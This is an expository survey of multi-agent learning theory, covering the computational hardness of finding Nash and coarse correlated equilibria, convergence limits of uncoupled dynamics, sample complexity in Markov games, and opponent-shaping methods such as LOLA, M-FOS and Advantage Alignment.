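No known learning rule is both practical and guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in every game, and researchers have proved that several broad classes of rule cannot guarantee this. In some games, learners may reach no equilibrium at all. In others, such as Hanabi and Diplomacy, self-play agents often settle on an equilibrium that their partners don't share.

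A learning rule can fail to find an equilibrium for three separate reasons. Finding one can take too much computation, even for a program that knows everyone's payoffs. Players who know only their own payoffs may never settle at an equilibrium, however long they play. And players who have to learn the payoffs by playing may need too many games, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

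### Computing an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point in place. The theorem gives no quick way to find that point. The complexity class PPAD contains search problems like this one, where a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, even for two players and a single round. An efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, and most researchers doubt one exists.

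In a one-shot game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to find than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find them. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, and multiplying their probabilities makes the conditions nonlinear. In two-player zero-sum games this requirement adds no difficulty, because if each player independently plays its own action frequencies from any coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

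*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a common reply from economists that players will reach an equilibrium eventually. PPAD-hardness does not refute this, because a rule might still get there slowly. It only makes it unlikely that any efficient rule gets there quickly in every game, since simulating such a rule would be an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria.

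### Players who know only their own payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's update can depend on its own payoffs and on how the others play, but not on the others' payoffs. Policy gradient self-play and regret matching are uncoupled, but Nash-Q is not, because each agent must observe everyone's rewards. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that responds only to the current policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

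*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) retells the argument with three players in a circle. Each player has two actions and wants to differ from the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ if it plays its first action and the next player plays the second, 1 in the reverse case, and 0 if they match. Player $i$ is willing to randomise only if the next player plays the first action with probability $a_i/(1+a_i)$. The game has a single equilibrium, in which each player's probability depends on the payoff of the player before it.

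If all three $a_i$ equal 1, everyone plays the first action half of the time. Now raise $a_3$ to 1.1. Player 1, who comes after player 3 in the circle, must move to $1.1/2.1=0.524$, while the other two stay at one half. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed. The proof then takes four steps:

1. In the altered game, a convergent rule must keep player 1 at rest at 0.524 while the others play one half.
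2. Player 1's rule depends only on its own payoffs, so it also rests at 0.524 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.
3. The same holds for every probability close to one half, so player 1 does not react at all to its own displacement. Neither do players 2 and 3.
4. Near an equilibrium, a matrix describes how each player's movement depends on each player's displacement. Step 3 makes its diagonal zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so their real parts add up to zero. Displacements die out at a steady rate only if all the real parts are negative, which is now impossible.

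In matching pennies, the pull towards a reference policy made each player react to its own displacement from equilibrium, which it did not do otherwise. In the three-player game, a player without memory cannot tell which point the pull should lead to.

Memory partly removes this barrier. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) study higher-order rules, which give each player extra internal variables, such as a forecast of its payoffs. An earlier rule of this type had already learned the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample. Toonsi and Shamma consider equilibria that use every action and have no other equilibrium nearby. For each such equilibrium, they prove that under a mild regularity condition some higher-order rule converges to it if play starts close enough.

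However, the rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games in which any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one game can never learn that of the other. Some equilibria can also only be learned by rules whose internal variables are unstable on their own. Such a rule may not end up playing a best response even when its payoffs stay constant.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong mention uncoupled rules with finite memory that bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game by experimenting at random. These rules search the space of policies, so they become slow in large games.

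### Rules that can use everyone's payoffs

The obstacle remains even when players know all the payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers any continuous, deterministic rule without memory, coupled or not, in a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. If play from every starting point converged to the loop, the space of all policy pairs would need to have a hole, as the loop does. It has none, so play from some starting points must fail to converge to an equilibrium. For the same reason, a disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

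Similarly, for a range of games close to this one, no rule converges to the set of approximate equilibria, even if each player may fall short of its best payoff by up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These theorems depend on a strict definition of convergence. Every equilibrium on the loop must be a resting point, and a single measure of progress must be constant on the loop and fall everywhere else. Biggar and colleagues point out that a trivial rule, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, reaches a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. Such rules satisfy even the strict definition in almost all games, namely those without numerical coincidences in their payoffs.

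The trivial rule is useless in practice because its first step requires knowing the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that any program that could compute each step of such a rule efficiently could also solve every PPAD problem efficiently. They show that another family of convergent rules, which divide the policy space into regions with one equilibrium each, is also intractable.

They conjecture more generally that no rule with efficient steps converges in every game unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. The conjecture remains open, and PPAD-hardness alone does not prove it, because a rule with efficient steps might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues proved a weaker version for rules with an efficiently computable measure of progress, assuming that PPAD is larger than CLS, a class of problems that algorithms can solve by continuous local improvement.

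### Coarse correlated equilibrium in Markov games

Coarse correlated equilibrium is the usual substitute for Nash equilibrium, but in Markov games it is also hard to compute if policies must be stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard. The result holds even for two-player games in which the players take turns and the discount factor is constant.

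When players take turns, only one player's action matters in each state, so a mediator has no actions to correlate. Any coarse correlated equilibrium then amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is as hard to find. Players also take turns in the two-state game of keeping and sending, in which value iteration cycled.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hardness does not come only from this collapse. The result covers games in which one player controls all transitions and both players affect the rewards. Coarse correlated equilibria need not reduce to Nash equilibria in these games, yet finding one is still PPAD-hard.

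Their proof turns a logic circuit with loops into a game. Finding a value of 0, 1 or "undetermined" for each wire so that every gate works is PPAD-complete. Each wire becomes a state in which two players, a controller and a second player, each choose 0 or 1. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller, so it copies the controller's choice. The controller earns 1 when the second player chooses 1, so a state is worth more to the controller if its wire carries a 1.

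A NOT gate shows how the transitions encode logic. In the state for the output wire, the controller's action 0 leads to the state for the input wire, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 1/16, the input state is worth at least 0.70 to the controller if the input wire carries a 1, and at most 0.30 if it carries a 0. The controller therefore chooses 0 when the input is 1, and 1 when the input is 0. The other gates work similarly, so any algorithm that found the equilibrium would also solve the circuit.

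Small changes to the problem remove the hardness. An efficient algorithm exists if the controller does not affect the rewards. In single-controller games, no-regret learning is also efficient if the players can draw one shared random seed before play and use it to choose each player's stationary policy. Their actions in different states then depend on the same seed, which allows more coordination than a stationary mediator can provide.

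Some of these results needed an extra assumption. They also differ in what they count as an equilibrium. Some require that no player can gain by changing strategy, whatever the starting state, while others require this only on average over starting states.

| No player can gain | Precision at which the problem is hard | Extra hypothesis in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| From any starting state | A fixed constant | None |
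| On average over starting states | An error that shrinks as the game grows | None |
| On average over starting states | A fixed constant | PCP-for-PPAD |

The average error can be small even if there are mistakes in a small share of states, and each such mistake may break a gate. The last row therefore requires that the circuit problem stay hard even when a small share of the gates may fail. This is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it formally.

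*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof of the original conjecture. The original is stronger than the versions that later papers use, which *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves are equivalent to one another. With OpenAI's proof, the result in the last row of the table no longer needs a hypothesis.

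Policies that also depend on the step number avoid the hardness. In a game with a last step, a program can solve the one-shot game in each state at that step, use the resulting values to build the one-shot games a step earlier, and repeat this back to the start. Each calculation uses only values that are already final, whereas the value of a stationary policy depends on itself. If the game has no last step, the program can truncate it after enough steps, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 1% of the largest possible return, 46 steps are enough.

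### Ten agents, ten million joint actions

Backward calculation requires the payoffs and transition probabilities, which learners have to discover. A method that estimates a value for each joint action must try all of them, and ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* that the number of samples needed to find a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case.

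V-learning, first published in 2020 for zero-sum games, avoids joint actions by aiming for a weaker equilibrium. For each state and step, each agent stores a single value and runs a separate no-regret learner over its own five actions. After a move, it gives that learner the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Optimistic estimates for rarely visited states encourage exploration. Because all agents have low regret in each state, their joint play there approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

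The policies that V-learning produces depend on the history of play, which makes them awkward to store and analyse. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first method that learns policies depending only on the state and the step without needing exponentially many samples. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) and independent work by Wang and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using policy replay. In each round, the agents collect fresh data by playing a random mixture of all their earlier policies, then compute new policies backwards from the last step.

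The table compares the theoretical guarantees. $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A$ the number of actions per agent, $m$ the number of agents and $\epsilon$ the most an agent can still gain by deviating. The last column uses $S=100$, $H=10$, $A=5$, $m=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

| Method | Equilibrium it learns | Episodes grow as | Value in the example |
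|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating all joint actions | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | $H^4S^2A^m/\epsilon^2$ | $9.8\times10^{16}$ |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated, history-dependent | $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{9}$ |
| V-learning | Correlated, history-dependent | $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$ | $2.5\times10^{10}$ |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Coarse correlated, by state and step | $H^{11}S^3A/\epsilon^3$ | $5\times10^{20}$ |
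| Policy replay, Cui and colleagues | Coarse correlated, by state and step | $H^6S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{12}$ |

The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so they describe growth but do not predict real training times. A method can still need a lot of training even if its requirements do not grow exponentially. On these numbers, the method by Daskalakis and colleagues would beat estimating all joint actions only with sixteen or more agents.

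V-learning also requires every agent to run it. Regret in a Markov game can grow exponentially with the length of the game when opponents behave arbitrarily. The guarantees in the table cover small games, where the algorithm stores a separate entry for each state. Cui et al. and Wang et al. extended them to certain linear approximations of the values, which are still far simpler than the neural networks used in practice.

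### Potential games and very large populations

Some general-sum games, such as Markov potential games, have enough structure for learners to reach a Nash equilibrium. In a Markov potential game, when one player alone changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as the potential, a single function of the joint policy that is the same for every player. The simplest case is a game in which all agents share one reward, where their common return is the potential.

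Congestion games are also potential games. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's travel time equals the number of cars on the chosen road. Each road with $n$ cars contributes $-(1+2+\dots+n)$ to the potential, and an empty road contributes 0. If both drivers use the same road, each trip takes 2 and the potential is $-3$. If one of them switches, that driver's travel time falls to 1 and the potential rises to $-2$, so both change by 1.

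If players take turns to improve their policies, and each improvement is worth at least $\epsilon$, the potential rises by at least $\epsilon$ every time. The potential has a maximum, so the process must stop, at an approximate Nash equilibrium. Cui and colleagues list a method that needs about $m^2H^4SA/\epsilon^3$ episodes, or $5\times10^{11}$ in the example above. Policy gradient methods also converge in these games, but their bounds include a factor that can be arbitrarily large because the methods do not explore. The equilibrium may also be a poor one. If two players earn 2 each when both choose A, 1 each when both choose B, and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by switching alone.

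Very large populations of similar agents allow another simplification, the mean-field game, which replaces all the other agents with the distribution $\mu$ of their states and actions. For example, a driver among thousands cares how many cars are on each road, not who is driving them. An equilibrium consists of a policy that is a best response to $\mu$, and a $\mu$ that results when everyone follows it. A learner can hold $\mu$ fixed, solve an ordinary Markov decision process, update $\mu$ and repeat. The number of actions to compare stays at five per state, however many agents there are.

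The approximation is good when no single agent matters much. With 1,000 drivers, one driver changes the share of traffic on a road by at most 0.001. However, repeated best responses to $\mu$ can cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Convergence proofs therefore add conditions, for example that a small change in the population changes the best policy only a little.

### Where ordinary learners end up

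Most general-sum games have neither a potential nor a large population of similar agents. In these games, policy gradient and actor-critic learners approach D'Andrea and Light's Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a condition on the whole training run rather than on one fixed policy.

Ordinary regret is difficult to use here because it depends on how much reward a player would have received by following another policy from the start. That policy would have led to different states and given the other agents different data to learn from, so the record of play doesn't show how they would have behaved.

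D'Andrea and Light therefore define a narrower regret, which allows only the deviations in their equilibrium condition, where one player changes its current action and everyone then follows the current joint policy. It measures how much more a player would have gained by taking the best single action on every visit to a state. If this regret goes to zero for all players, the states and policies that occur during training approach the equilibrium.

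They prove that this regret vanishes if a learner has low regret among the actions in each state and accurately estimates the value of the current joint policy. They analyse two standard learners that meet these conditions. The actor-critic method learns during one continuous run and sees the other players' actions, but not their policies or payoffs. The policy gradient method sees only the states and its own actions and payoffs, and keeps its policy fixed within each episode. Its expected regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes.

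D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse. For every equilibrium of this kind, they construct learners that have both abilities and whose play converges to it. Predicting which of these equilibria will appear, or even ruling any out, therefore requires more information than these two abilities, such as the starting policies or the update rule.

With many players, the condition can come close to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light consider games such as routing, in which the next state depends on a weighted total of everyone's actions and no player has an outsized weight. If training covers every state and the value estimates are accurate, averaging the learners' joint actions in each state gives an approximate stationary equilibrium, with an error proportional to one over the number of players. This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern games with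 two players who each have a large effect on the other's returns.

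## How can an agent anticipate and influence another agent's learning?

An agent that knows how another agent learns can influence the outcome of that learning. A naive learner ignores this possibility because it improves its own reward while treating the other agents as fixed. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer another agent's learning. The "opponent" may also be a partner with whom cooperation is beneficial.

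### Why naive learners defect

The usual test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play repeatedly and remember the previous round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

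With these payoffs, defecting always earns a player 1 more in the current round, and the partner's cooperation is always worth 2. Cooperating therefore pays only if it makes the partner sufficiently more likely to cooperate next time. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $p$ after the player cooperates and $q$ after the player defects. Cooperating pays when

$$2\gamma(p-q)>1$$

With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues use, $p-q$ must exceed 0.52. Tit-for-tat has a difference of 1. If $p$ and $q$ were random numbers between 0 and 1, their difference would exceed 0.52 only about 11% of the time. Most naive learners and their partners therefore begin by defecting more. Soon neither reacts to the other's cooperation, so defecting is the best response. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round.

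### Committing first

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader commits to a policy before the other player moves, and the follower then plays its best response. The leader picks the policy whose best response suits it:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\ u_1\big(\pi_1,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_1)\big)$$

In the example by Shoham and colleagues, the row player acted as a Stackelberg leader by playing Up until the column player learned to answer with Right.

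A game with two numbers shows what commitment is worth. Player 1 chooses $x$, player 2 chooses $y$, and their returns are

$$V_1=y-\tfrac12x^2,\qquad V_2=xy-\tfrac12y^2$$

Player 1's payoff is $y-\tfrac12x^2$, and player 2 does best by setting $y=x$. If player 1 is a naive learner, it treats $y$ as fixed, so its gradient is $-x$ and it lowers $x$ to 0. Player 2 then lowers $y$ to 0, and both earn nothing. A Stackelberg leader knows that $y$ will end up equal to $x$, so it maximises $x-\tfrac12x^2$ and chooses $x=1$. Both players then earn 0.5.

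### Differentiating through the other agent's step

Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), anticipates a single learning step of the opponent. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies, a naive opponent's next step is

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is its step size. A LOLA agent evaluates its own return after that step, which for small steps is approximately

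$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

It then differentiates this expression with respect to $\theta_1$, taking into account that $\Delta\theta_2$ also depends on $\theta_1$. With a step size of $\delta$, the update is

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

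In the last term, called the shaping term, the mixed second derivative $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ measures how player 1's policy changes the direction in which player 2 learns. The other factor measures how much player 1 gains when player 2 moves in that direction. Foerster and colleagues omit a further term that reflects how $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ depends on $\theta_1$.

In the game with two numbers, $\partial V_1/\partial y$ and $\partial^2V_2/\partial x\,\partial y$ both equal 1, and the omitted term is zero. An opponent step of size 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to player 1's gradient, which becomes $0.5-x$. Player 1 settles at 0.5 and player 2 follows. Anticipating more steps of the same size brings player 1 closer to full commitment:

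| What player 1 anticipates | $x$ and $y$ at the end | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Two steps | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Three steps | 0.875 | 0.492 | 0.383 |
| Player 2's full response | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Player 2 cannot shape player 1 in return, because player 1's gradient does not depend on $y$.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's shaping term rewards an agent for answering cooperation with cooperation, since this pushes the other agent's next learning update towards cooperation. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged a reward of −1.06 per round. Foerster and colleagues also paired different learning rules, including a second-order LOLA that assumes its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row learner's return.

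| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA whether its opponent is naive or already uses LOLA. If a LOLA agent facing another LOLA agent switches to the second-order version, its payoff falls from −1.04 to −1.17. Two LOLA learners are therefore in equilibrium among these three rules, which is the property Shoham and colleagues required of learning rules under their normative purpose. Foerster and colleagues did not prove this for other rules, and they expected that LOLA might be exploitable.

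"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tests its method in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to the other agent's true parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from its behaviour.

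### When both agents expect the other to yield

LOLA can also make learning worse. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, imagine two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and push with forces $x$ and $y$. They try to minimise the losses

$$L_1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L_2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

Naive learners settle at points where $x+y=1$, and their losses add up to 0. Each LOLA rider expects that pushing harder will make the other ease off, so both push harder. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at $x+y=4/3$, where their losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

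They trace it to the shaping term, which treats the opponent's next step as a reaction to a change the opponent has not yet seen. An older method, LookAhead, anticipates the opponent's step but does not try to influence it. LookAhead provably converges to a game's stable fixed points (the counterpart of minima in ordinary optimisation) if it starts close enough and takes small steps. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

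Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds back a fraction of the shaping term and recalculates that fraction at every step. It shrinks the fraction when the full term would push against LookAhead's direction or when the agents are near a fixed point. SOS keeps LookAhead's convergence guarantee. It learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did, and its average loss in the tandem game was 0.

SOS still assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when two SOS agents play each other. One remedy is to define higher levels of LOLA, each of which assumes that the opponent is one level below. The updates may not converge as the level increases. In the tandem game, with a step size of 1 and both riders starting at 0, the update is 2 for a naive learner, 6 for LOLA, 14 for the next level and 30 for the one after.

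Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, skip the ladder. Consistent LOLA trains a neural network for each player to output its step, $f_1$ or $f_2$, until the two satisfy

$$f_1=-\alpha\nabla_{\theta_1}L_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2),\qquad f_2=-\alpha\nabla_{\theta_2}L_2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)$$

so that each player's step is correct given the other's. Researchers had suspected that LOLA's wrong assumption about its opponent caused the failure on the tandem. Willi and colleagues refuted this by proving that consistent steps can also miss the stable fixed points, so the arrogance comes from shaping itself.

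Consistency did make learning more robust to large steps. In one test, a player offers to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject an unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. At a high step size, only COLA consistently reached the equal split. At low step sizes, every method reached the unequal split, and every method led to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. POLA, from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), reduces a separate weakness of LOLA, its sensitivity to how a network encodes its policy.

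### Shaping over many updates

All these methods require the opponent's learning rule and look only a step or so ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both restrictions by treating shaping as a reinforcement learning problem. Its method, M-FOS, uses a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game.

1. A meta-policy observes both players' latest policies, or a record of recent play in games too large for that.
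2. It chooses the policy that its player will use in the next episode.
3. The players play the episode, and its return is the meta-policy's reward.
4. The opponent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.

After many episodes (100 in the matrix games), an ordinary method such as PPO updates the meta-policy to increase the total reward. The meta-policy thus learns from experience how the opponent responds over the long run, without second derivatives or a model of the opponent's learning rule.

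Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile. For the payoffs above, one such policy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects. Ignoring discounting, an opponent who always cooperates then earns −1.57 per round, more than the −2 from always defecting, so a naive learner moves towards cooperation. The extortioner earns −0.71, which is 1.29 more than under mutual defection, while the opponent gains only 0.43. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

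If both players use the extortion policy above, they eventually defect in the same round, and neither ever cooperates again. Each could then earn more by offering the other better terms. Lu and colleagues start by training an M-FOS agent against naive learners and gradually replace them with another M-FOS agent, and the two agents learn to reciprocate. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners when it trains against them, and reciprocating when it trains with another M-FOS agent.

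In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of training partners matters for M-FOS. They scored each method on how well it did in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself, setting the worst entrant in their tournament to 0 and the best to 1. M-FOS scored 0.005 when trained against naive learners and 1.028 when trained with other M-FOS agents. The second version was not an entrant, so its score could exceed 1.

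M-FOS is hard to scale because one network must produce or steer another network's policy. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), uses a single recurrent network that acts directly in the game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that such a network needs memory of the current episode to play strategies like tit-for-tat, and memory of earlier episodes to detect how the opponent is changing. SHAPER keeps memory of earlier episodes by carrying its hidden state from one episode to the next.

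COALA-PG, a policy gradient method from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), also acts on its own history. When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together, each also facing naive learners, they learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, with average rewards of 0.850 and 0.853. The paper predicts that COALA-PG would extort a LOLA agent if it trained against one that repeatedly restarted from scratch, since only COALA-PG would learn across the restarts.

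### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's second derivatives require too much computation for large networks. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would involve about a trillion terms. *LOQA* (2024) avoids this by assuming that the opponent chooses actions using a softmax over their Q-values, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely. An agent can then shape its opponent's behavior by changing those Q-values.

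Advantage Alignment starts from the same assumption and ends with a small change to the ordinary policy gradient. Player 1 replaces its usual advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

$A^2_t$ is player 2's advantage, and $\beta$ sets how sharply player 2 favours its better actions. The bracketed sum measures how well player 1 has done recently. If player 1 has done well, it raises the probability of actions that also benefit player 2, which rewards player 2's earlier behaviour and makes it more likely to recur. If player 1 has done badly, the sign flips and player 1 favours actions that hurt player 2.

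Suppose player 1 can do player 2 a favour that lowers player 1's return by 0.2 and raises player 2's by 1, so $A^1_t=-0.2$ and $A^2_t=1$, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If player 1's only earlier advantage was $+0.5$ in the previous round, the modified advantage is $-0.2+0.9\times0.45=0.205$, and player 1 learns to do the favour more often. If that earlier advantage was $-0.5$, the modified advantage is $-0.605$, and player 1 learns to withhold the favour. Player 1 needs player 2's advantages only during training.

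With more players, the formula adds the other players' advantages together. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tests this in InvestESG, a simulation where companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. In the original simulation, even extreme rewards for green investment barely changed the outcome, so there was no dilemma to solve. The researchers created one by making each dollar spent on reducing risk 70 times as effective.

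Advantage Alignment agents then finished with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with green rewards. They spent the least on reducing risk but reached the same final climate risk, because they timed the spending better and shared its cost. PPO agents that maximised everyone's summed reward fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment gave steady results with up to ten agents. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one network and all investors shared another, while the PPO agents had separate networks because sharing made them perform worse.

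Duque and colleagues suggest that part of this success does not come from shaping. While an agent is improving, its value estimates lag behind its policy, so its actions look better than expected on average. The bracketed sum is then usually positive, and the extra term acts like a direct reward for other players' gains. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents from settling on defection. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment and LOQA out of their tournament because neither method, run with its published settings, passed their reproduction check.

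### Shaping what others believe

In games with hidden roles, an agent can influence others without changing how they learn, because its actions affect what they believe about it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) models each observer as applying Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks a player is a spy with probability 0.4, and the player then does something that spies do 20% of the time and loyal players 60% of the time. The observer's probability that the player is a spy falls to $0.08/(0.08+0.36)\approx0.18$.

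D-BOS estimates what other agents will believe about the agent's role several actions ahead, and learns how valuable each set of beliefs is to the agent. It then differentiates through Bayes' rule to find which behaviour leads to valuable beliefs. LOLA similarly differentiates through the opponent's parameter update, but a belief over a few roles is much smaller than a network. D-BOS does not require deception, so the agent may hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies. Off-belief learning, by contrast, removes this kind of signalling from Hanabi so that agents that have not trained together can cooperate.

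In Avalon, a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage a team, the shaping agent won 34% of games with ordinary PPO, 24% with an earlier method that rewards deception directly, and 56% with the best version of D-BOS, which modelled each observer's viewpoint separately. In a larger visual game called Rescue-the-General, looking three actions ahead raised the win rate from 10% to 21%, though with a standard error of 14 points, and looking five ahead cut it to 7%. Sane and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the estimated beliefs, which accumulate with each step. All opponents had trained alongside the agent, so its influence on unfamiliar players is unknown.

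### Cooperation without explicit shaping

The mutual pressure that turned M-FOS agents from extortion to cooperation can also arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which read the whole history of an episode, on the prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities. An episode lasted 100 rounds, and the learner was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

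The learners converged to cooperation with either of two training methods, a standard policy gradient and a method based on predicting the rest of the game. Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection:

- **No fixed strategies.** The learners trained only against each other.
- **No need to infer the partner.** The learners received a fixed opponent's strategy at the start, or a label saying that the opponent was another learner.

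To explain this, the researchers recreated the process in stages. A learner trained only against fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy and move to a best response within the episode. They then froze its parameters, but it still adapted within each episode, which made it a kind of naive learner. A new agent trained against it learned extortion. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, first within episodes and then in what their networks learned.

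The stages support the explanation that adaptable agents invite extortion and that mutual extortion gives way to cooperation. The experiments covered only one two-player game with small networks, so they don't show how common this is elsewhere. Players who know which round is last also have a reason to defect in it, and therefore in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable learner might not do so.

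### A learning rule found by search

Researchers designed the update rules of LOLA, SOS and Advantage Alignment by hand, while M-FOS and SHAPER encode theirs in a network that needs retraining for each game. Lee and colleagues instead searched for an explicit rule, which they called DUOS. After each 20-round match, a small network takes the agent's own record of play and payoffs as input and outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in each of the five situations. DUOS has no access to the opponent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

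The search rewarded rules that earned a high return over a lifetime of 100 matches, each lifetime starting from a random policy. Of the training opponents, 40% were copies of the rule, 40% were naive learners, and the other 20% always cooperated or always defected. Six further rounds, modelled on PSRO, each trained a new exploiter against the current rule and added it to the opponents. These rounds reduced the rule's exploitability in iterated matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

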